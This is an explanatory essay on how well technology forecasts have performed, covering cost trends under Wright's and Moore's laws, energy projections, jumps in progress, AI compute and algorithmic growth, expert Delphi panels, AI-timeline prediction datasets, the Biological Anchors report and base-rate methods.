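Technologies that improve quickly are also more erratic. Across the 53, *K* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A product improving at a rate of 0.5 a year, about as fast as transistors did, should have a *K* of about 0.40. With 20 past changes, its cost in ten years would be uncertain by a factor of about eight, which is about four years of progress at that rate. For the solar-like technology in the example, a factor of 2.2 is about eight years of progress. Forecasters can therefore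 give a narrower range of dates for when a fast-improving technology will reach some level than they can for a slow one, as long as the trend lasts.

### Trend lines against experts and energy models

Energy has supplied the best recent tests, because governments needed cost forecasts and the outcomes are now known. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams made the projections using the large economic models that inform international climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied that solar systems would fall to 77% of their 2010 cost, but they fell to about 20%.

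The teams called these figures projections and did not intend them as forecasts. Many of their models included Wright's law, but the modellers had also limited how fast solar power could spread and set a "floor" below which its cost could not fall. Actual costs have already fallen below several of these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors.

They also ran hindcasts with a version of Wright's law that gives a range of probabilities. Most of the later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, but their ranges were already wide because the cost record was short and volatile. All these hindcasts again used the real deployment figures, so they support using Wright's law to estimate costs from a production plan but don't test whether anyone could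 have predicted the production.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) took probability ranges that specialists had given in earlier surveys, produced ranges for the same technologies from four models based on Wright's or Moore's law, and compared both with costs in 2019. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, onshore and offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolyser.

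The models forecast costs more accurately than the experts did. The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts did worse partly because they were overconfident. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

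Both groups were too pessimistic, however. Their central forecasts were higher than the real 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, making the past a poor guide. The sample is also small, with six related technologies over at most ten years, and it contains fewer than six independent tests if one policy change sped up several of them together. *Clean technology cost projections*, from 2025, nevertheless describes many published projections for solar power and batteries as still too high.

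Experts may be more useful if asked about a technology's characteristics instead of its rate of progress. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked specialists how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised, both of which specialists can judge well. The researchers then looked up how fast costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. For solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Forecasters can use this method when a technology is too new to have a trend of its own.

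### Which technologies have a trend to extend

The technologies in these tests are not a representative sample. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production figures for each product, measured in a unit that stayed comparable throughout. This excluded products that failed within a few years, such as AT&T's Picturephone, and inventions that never reached the market and so had no price.

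Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these had shown no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record, but a forecaster in the 1970s could not have known that nuclear power would fail to improve. American forecasts of its cost were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. The error bars are therefore right for technologies that we already know kept improving, but probably too narrow for a new technology that might not.

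According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better mining equipment has only offset the exhaustion of the easiest deposits. Carbon capture has been used commercially for fifty years without getting cheaper. Solar modules, batteries and transistors are among the few technologies whose costs have fallen, but once a technology begins to improve in this way, its rate of improvement tends to be remarkably steady.

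Even in that group, production growth eventually slows. Successful products usually follow an S-curve, with a long period of exponential growth that levels off when most potential buyers have one. Under Wright's law, costs then fall more slowly too. Most records in the databases end before this happens, so the hindcasts provide little evidence about it.

Trends can also speed up. Nagy and colleagues mention evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which would make Moore's law reliable only over shorter ones. In space launch, *From Sputnik to Starship* found signs that costs began falling more steeply with experience around 2010. Its central forecast assumes that payloads keep growing at their 2010–2025 rate, and it projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The paper also includes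 forecasts based on growth rates from longer and shorter periods, because the choice of starting year is partly arbitrary.

A forecaster using Wright's law also has to decide whose production experience to count. If a Chinese factory learns to make electrolysers more cheaply, European costs may or may not fall too. *The structure of technological learning* shows that these assumptions can produce materially different forecasts for electrolysers, even when forecasters agree on the cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production.

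### How often do trends jump?

Both formulas assume that progress is gradual. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to find out how often progress is not gradual. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the past trend the progress came. If a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two a year, a reading of 800 five years later would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. The investigation classed jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of more than a hundred as large.

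AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly departed from a well-established trend and produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate in one jump. Another 53 events produced smaller or more doubtful jumps. Twelve of the trends, about a third, contained at least one of the large, clear jumps, but the researchers had chosen trends likely to have them, so a third is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead reviews 50 technologies, judges that 12 had big jumps, and guesses that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%, which the paper considers probably still too high.

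The risk of a large jump away from a trend looks small in any given year. AI Impacts found about one large, clear jump per thousand years of trend, which would mean a 2% chance of one during a twenty-year forecast. I would not rely on that figure for a centuries-old trend, because the data for some of the years counted are very poor.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten events, some of which came from new physics. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. In 1945, the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Extrapolating from past progress in chemical explosives would not have predicted this jump.

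Other jumps were more foreseeable. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane made the first non-stop flight at about four times their speed. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count towards the record until one could fly the 1,600 miles required. Intercontinental missiles overtook aircraft in 1957 in much the same way. Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump.

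Whether a technology appears to have jumped ahead of its trend can also depend on the measure used or the curve fitted to past data. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier ships better. In AI, neither chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 nor the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet showed a jump of more than ten years.

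### Computing power and algorithms in AI

AI abilities don't have a unit cost as solar panels do, so forecasters often extrapolate the inputs used to build AI systems. The main inputs are computing power, usually called compute, and the efficiency of the software that uses it. Grace's 2013 study for MIRI found that in areas such as chess and factoring large numbers, better algorithms had contributed between half as much and about as much to progress as better hardware.

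Progress in both has since been much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000 times. The 90% range for yearly growth is four- to sixfold. Even if the trend never changes, that narrow range compounds over five years to total growth of between about 1,000 and 7,800 times.

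Most of the growth in compute comes from spending. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these account for the roughly fivefold annual growth in compute. Farmer and Lafond tested trends like the improvement in chips, but not trends like the growth in spending, which can't continue for long. At 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion training run would be followed five years later by one costing $525 billion. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at the present rate, compute would rise about sevenfold in five years instead of about 3,000-fold.

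Epoch AI expects the present trends to continue through 2030. One related trend has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models, but it has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Extending the earlier trend for two years would have predicted a rise of 12 points, compared with an actual rise of 28.

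Software progress is harder to measure. Researchers usually define it as the yearly reduction in the compute needed to train a model to a given level. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates that seem to agree: an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the requirement halves every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), Dario Amodei's of about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' of about threefold. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

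The data are poor because companies often don't reveal how much compute they used, and because models soon master the tests that researchers use to compare them. Some estimates also assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the growth rate in one of the author's own papers up to nine times too high. None of the estimates fully includes post-training, the later stage of training that produces reasoning models.

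A deeper difficulty is that some software improvements save more compute in larger models. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. Extending those results to a training run of 10²³ calculations gives a gain of over 20,000 times, though the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸, a hundred thousand times fewer. If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new algorithms comes from using a few old ones with more compute.

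Forecasters then face the same problem as with Moore's and Wright's laws. Compute has grown so steadily that it is hard to tell whether software progress comes with the passage of time or with scale. The difference would become visible if spending levelled off. Progress that depends on scale would slow as well, and a forecaster who had extended each trend separately would have overestimated progress. There is some evidence against the view that software progress depends on scale. Epoch AI's author notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data is the more likely explanation.

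## What can forecasters do when no trend leads to the event?

A record of falling costs does not show when a technology that doesn't exist yet will first work. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge based his 1993 forecast of AI on trends in computer hardware. When he reprinted the forecast ten years later, he added that people might have enough hardware for AI and still lack the software.

In 2013 MIRI set out two conditions a trend would have to meet before forecasters could use it to predict when AI will arrive. Progress would have to be steady enough to extrapolate, and some level on the trend would have to mean that AI had arrived. Computer chess met the first condition. In 1989, 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One gave the correct year, 1997, and 28 gave later years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was almost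 exactly right because he extended the trend. But chess failed the second condition. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines, but the program that won in 1997 could only play chess.

The timing of a discovery is hard to predict even when everyone agrees on what remains to be discovered. According to a later account that MIRI quotes, the mathematician David Hilbert guessed in a lecture in the early 1920s when three results would be proved. He thought everyone present would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He expected some of them to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is above 2. He expected none of them to see a proof that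 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

The proofs came in the opposite order. Rodion Kuzmin proved the third result around 1930, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI system Claude in November 2026, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), whose software checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

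Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explain the difficulty by separating "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that mostly takes time and money, and people predict it fairly well. Even video games, which need a lot of creative work, usually aren't absurdly late. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet, and their example of a problem that needs one is the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power treats AI as grind, so it also needs an argument that no new ideas are necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left this argument out.

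### How RAND questioned its experts

Without a trend, forecasters can ask people who know the field. When Gordon and Helmer did this at RAND in 1963 and 1964, they used the Delphi method because they distrusted meetings, where a good speaker can win with a bad argument, people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public, and individuals tend to go along with the majority. Delphi participants answer by questionnaire and never learn who gave which answer.

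Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half worked for RAND or advised it. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 members replied each time. On the science panel, the rounds went as follows:

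1. Members listed inventions and discoveries that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items.
2. Members divided their probability for each item among future periods, which gave the researchers each person's even-odds year and the panel's median.
3. The researchers judged that the panel roughly agreed on ten items, and asked anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They chose 17 of the other 39 for further work, reworded some of them, and asked for new dates. Members whose dates were unusually early or late had to give reasons.
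4. Members saw the majority's view of the items still in dispute, along with the minority's reasons for rejecting it, and gave their dates again.

One item was the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities. The median estimate of the year by which this had an even chance of happening was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. By the end, half the answers lay between 1980 and 2000, although a minority had objected that research had barely begun and that the public would resist.

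The median shifted by 67 years in a few months, too quickly for progress in pharmacology to be the cause. The question's wording had changed, and so had some of the panel's members. Gordon and Helmer could only guess that clearer wording had narrowed the range of answers, and were even less sure what had moved the median. Across all the repeated questions, the middle half of the final answers typically covered five-eighths as many years as the middle half of the first answers. This shows that the experts came to agree more closely, but they could have agreed on a wrong date. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that reporting the group's answers back to its members put mild, anonymous social pressure on them.

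The wording of the question affected the automation panel's answers about intelligent machines. At first, at least a quarter of its members answered "never". The researchers then asked about a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and in the last round they explained that "understand" meant only that it could answer printed questions. The final median was 1990, with half the answers between 1984 and 2000. RAND's picture of the year 2000 includes "high-IQ machines", a phrase that Muehlhauser found too vague to score, but it almost certainly comes from this much more precise question.

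The panels disagreed more about events they expected later. If the median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about ⅔*x* to 1⅔*x* years away. For an event with a median date of 2000, the range was 1988 to 2024. Members who gave years for both 50% and 90% confidence typically put the second 1.8 times as far away as the first.

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that panel members had answered questions outside their own specialities, which diluted the answers of those who knew most. They also thought they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons and let the rest of the panel criticise those reasons, since otherwise the method simply favours the middle of the range. They thought these faults affected ordinary uses of expert opinion at least as much. That is a fair argument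 for using Delphi instead of a committee meeting, but it doesn't make Delphi's dates reliable.

One panellist worried that publishing a forecast might change the event. Gordon and Helmer replied that if publishing a probability of *x* changes the real probability to *f*(*x*), the forecaster needs a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. For example, if a higher published figure attracts more money to the field, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.3 + 0.5*x*, the value is 60%, because publishing 60% makes the probability 60%. Such a value always exists if *f* has no sudden jumps, but to find it the forecaster must also predict how readers will react.

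### When does experience make someone a good forecaster?

Armstrong and Sotala draw on work by the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts do best when a task repeats, the cues they rely on stay the same, and they soon learn whether they were right. It also helps if they can break the problem into parts and analyse them objectively. Weather forecasters work in conditions like these, since they make a similar forecast every day and see the result the next.

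The first human-level AI is a single event, and those who forecast it may wait decades for the result. Signs that seemed important in 1976, such as skill at chess, may mean little by the time anyone can check the forecast. Of the ten conditions on Armstrong and Sotala's list, AI forecasts clearly met only one, that people expect some errors. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that forecasters can do better by practising on related questions with early answers, or by stating their reasoning as a model. In many fields, a simple formula built from the experts' own criteria predicts better than the experts do.

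That research gives a reason to doubt the forecasts but doesn't measure how bad they are. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that experts predict many things very well, including eclipses, chemical reactions and the existence of the Higgs boson. It finds the usual grounds for dismissing AI forecasts fairly weak. The predicted dates differed by a century or so, so many had to be wrong, but the spread of dates could still be informative.

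### A collection of 95 AI dates

Armstrong and Sotala tested AI forecasts using a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for MIRI. It held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single date, using the midpoint if the person had given a range.

The most common prediction was that AI was about 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing, and that current forecasts probably contained the same errors as the failed ones. They rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save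 them from death, because only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. The column that they had apparently used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

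| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now looked different, though some were tiny. Everyone except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which rules out recent predictions about the distant future. Some of the clustering may also come from the midpoint rule. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that the rule can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although people probably mean much the same by both.

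AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries and added some missing predictions, which left 65. Predictions made before and after 2000 still put AI a similar number of years away. This is some evidence that forecasters were not responding to events, since AI can't have been about thirty years away in both 1980 and 2010. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to show much change.

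### Who makes predictions, and which ones get recorded?

People who expect rapid progress in a field are more likely to join it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers are therefore likely to expect AI too soon, and that researchers who chose to work on AGI are likely to be more optimistic still. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts took that gap of about two decades as an upper limit on the extra bias among AGI researchers, because some of the gap might come from their knowing more.

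Predictions of early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so someone collecting predictions from the books will find only the early ones. In a real case, the original database included Kurzweil's side of a bet that a computer would pass the Turing test (a test of whether it can pass for human in conversation) by 2029, but left out his opponent's.

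AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that these publication effects moved the median date less than a decade earlier. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* cites an older survey as a hint of the same effects. In 1973, Donald Michie asked 63 people working in or near AI when machines would reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer, given by 26 of them, was more than fifty years.

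Adding a decade or two to the published dates to correct for these biases would probably have made them less accurate. Dario Amodei's and Ege Erdil's present forecasts range from about 2027 to 2045. That range is closer to the AGI researchers' 2033 than to the other AI researchers' 2051, and is furthest from the "others", whose median was 2101. The AGI researchers may well have joined the field because they were optimists, but their optimism could still have been right, and the data could not show whether their forecasts came from optimism or knowledge.

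### Building a forecast from parts

A forecaster can also ask people for opinions about the causes of an event and calculate its date from their answers. MIRI's web application The Uncertain Future did this in 2009. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) wanted an alternative to futurists' habit of describing one vivid future and becoming too sure of it.

Users answered separate questions about how long Moore's law would last, how much computation a model of the brain would need, and how likely a nuclear war or similar disaster was. They drew a probability curve for each answer and could consult experts' views on subjects they knew little about. The program then combined the curves in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

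One step of the program calculated the probability that AI modelled on the brain would exist by each year and combined it with the user's probability for other kinds of AI, treating the two as independent. For example, if the chances by 2050 are 30% and 40%, the chance that neither exists is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so the chance of at least one is 58%. But if both kinds need the same cheap computers, they will tend to arrive or fail together, and 58% is too high.

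The calculation often surprised people because the future they thought most likely had less than half of the total probability. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of coming true. Two users who disagreed about AI could also find out which answer caused the disagreement. But the program covered only the causes its designers had included, and it gave users no new evidence about them.

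### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called *Biological Anchors*. It compared the computation needed to train a transformative AI with the amount that developers could afford each year. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. Cotra estimated four things:

- how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020;
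- how fast better software would reduce that amount;
- how fast computation would get cheaper;
- how much more developers would be willing to spend.

The first of these was the hardest, because nobody had built such an AI. Cotra used quantities from biology as "anchors" and gave each one a weight. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would need to plan, from seconds to years. The highest anchor, about 10⁴⁵, was an estimate of all the calculations done by animal brains during evolution.

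The other three estimates together give the growth of "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. In simplified form, the wait is then

years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

The full model had a median date of 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median to 2043.

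Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, looked back at these forecasts. It drew on John Crox's comparison of their assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025 and projections for the next few years. In the table below, the training compute figure under "Cotra and Davidson" follows from the other two in its column, and the last row assumes a gap of twelve powers of ten.

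| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Software efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Years to close the gap | 22 | 12 |

Spending and prices had gone roughly as expected. The models did not account for developers letting training runs last longer, so their forecasts of growth in computation were somewhat too low. The larger error was in software, which accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put the later figures into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

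Cotra based her estimate of software progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match the AlexNet system fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly measure and improve their efficiency at building something that doesn't exist. According to Alexander, later research found much faster progress on hard tasks, where the easy improvements have not yet run out, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

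Cotra had written that she spent less time on software than on any other part of the model. Grace's study for MIRI was the only other systematic work she knew of, and she relied on a colleague's summary of it. More research on the rate of software progress would have been far more useful than further work on the anchors. Even the corrected rate may be too low. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is tenfold a year, and the same calculation then gives a wait of under eight years from 2020.

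The model was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now considered typical. One cause, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out, was that it used single values for the rate of software progress and the fall in prices. The Uncertain Future would have required a probability curve for each, and a curve wide enough to include threefold growth would have given the 2030s much more probability.

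### Was the method wrong, or only a number?

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the method itself. In Alexander's account, he did not believe that the computation done by brains or evolution showed how much an AI would need. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of 1900 technology would have built a 1920 aeroplane. Even if existing methods would take until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find better ones first, so the forecast date should be earlier.

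Alexander thinks the results mostly support Cotra on method. AI improved largely because developers used more effective compute, and no new approach replaced the old one. He concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. The strange anchors roughly cancel out, since some are high and others low. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours or days ahead, hardly changes the result.

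*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that this cancellation is not reassuring. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have little to do with how humans became intelligent. If an economist's growth forecast included a chance of total collapse at the Second Coming and an equal chance of a boom after aliens land, the prime minister would doubt the middle of the forecast too.

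The reply also explains when estimates built from parts can work. If an estimate multiplies five guesses, and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But if one guess is wrong by a factor of a million, so is the result, however good the other four are. The method therefore suits quantities that people roughly understand, such as the cost of distributing malaria nets. Cotra understood chip prices fairly well, but nobody knew how much computation a human-level AI would need. Nobody knows now either, so Alexander's finding that her anchors seem about right depends on a guess about how much further AI has to go.

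They also disagree about reasoning models, which Alexander considers too small a change to explain the error in Cotra's forecast. The reply treats these models as the kind of development Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4 but used only about twice as much computation in training. Epoch AI's capability index has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared, so the change was not small. But they are language models with further training, which makes them a poor example of a new approach replacing the old one.

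Some readers suspected that the date had come before the estimates meant to support it. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that "social pressures and vibes" had determined a respectable answer, and that if the software estimate had been higher, other numbers would have changed to compensate. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose, because there was only one suitable study. The commenter then pointed to her 2022 update, which brought her median forward to 2040 through about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of software progress. The update shows that reasonable versions of the model could give quite different dates, but not whether pressure influenced her choice, which outsiders could not easily determine. A model with many adjustable parts is open to this suspicion even when its author is honest, as the commenter believed Cotra was.

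### Base rates for something that has never happened

A forecaster who distrusts both experts and models can start from the record of failure. If people have tried to do something for *n* years without success, how likely are they to succeed next year? A classic answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that the yearly chance of success, *p*, is constant but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all values of *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). It follows that

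probability of no success in the next *m* years = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

AI research got its name at a conference in 1956. By the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing human-level AI, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance that it will do so in 2021 and an even chance that it will happen by the end of 2085.

This result depends heavily on the start date and the assumed chance of success in the first year, neither of which can be determined from the record. If the count starts in 2012, when AlexNet made neural networks popular, there were only eight years of failure and the odds become even in 2029. Laplace's rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for a problem as hard as AI. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100 instead, *n* + 1 in the formula becomes *n* + 99, and the date of even odds moves to 2183.

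Forecasters can also count research effort instead of years. If a field does as much work in the next decade as in its whole history, Laplace's rule gives it about an even chance of success in that decade. Open Philanthropy called its version of this approach "semi-informative priors" because the forecaster uses some outside knowledge to make choices such as what to count. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Open Philanthropy's version gave significantly later dates than Cotra's model.

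Laplace's rule assumes that future attempts will be like past ones. For the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved since 1859, it gave a chance of about 0.6% for 2026. A single surprise proves little, because events with a 0.6% chance sometimes happen. But djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on LessWrong in December 2026, analysed the 100 open problems in mathematics that papers mention most often. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year and fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025 combined.

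At the average rate of those 34 years, a forecaster would have expected less than half a problem to be solved in six months. Even assuming that every year would match the record, the forecaster would have expected only two. Djbinder also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

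The old base rate described how often human mathematicians solved famous problems. According to djbinder's figures, it stopped applying in 2026, probably because AI systems could make many more attempts. A forecaster who had counted attempts instead of years would have come closer, but would also have had to predict when AI would become good at mathematics, which they could not have done from the record of unsolved problems. Base rates from before 2026 are probably safer to use for technologies that depend on clinical trials or building power stations, because AI can't yet repeat those steps thousands of times in a week.

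## How accurate have large collections of long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers have graded old collections of long-range technology forecasts and found success rates ranging from 14% to 89%. Some of that range reflects real differences between the forecasts, but much of it comes from differences in what the graders counted as a success.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute and made Kahn the leading figure in futurology. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

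Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant wrong, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 did. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast that got a 2 from seven raters and a 3 from the eighth would fail.

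The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication passed, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright argues that forecasters did better in computing and communication because they had a trend to extend, as both had been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967.

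Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser found a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which the book describes as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably gave the hundred innovations on the main list more than 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50%.

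Whether the forecasters were overconfident is a separate question from how much they knew, though. Getting 45 right might be impressive or poor, depending on how likely those innovations seemed in 1967, and nobody asked other experts at the time.

### Arriving near the forecast date

An innovation on Kahn and Wiener's list could arrive in any year up to 2000. The Tauri Group, an American analysis firm working for the Defense Department, used a rule that also tests the date. A forecast succeeds only if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the forecast year, so an event that comes too early also counts as a failure. For a ten-year forecast made in 1990, the event must happen between 1997 and 2003. For a thirty-year forecast made in 1970, it must happen between 1991 and 2009.

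Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used the firm's collection of about 300 technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. The success rates were 38–39% at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% at eleven years or more, as quoted by Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Of the nine attributes examined, only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect, with quantitative methods doing better than qualitative ones.

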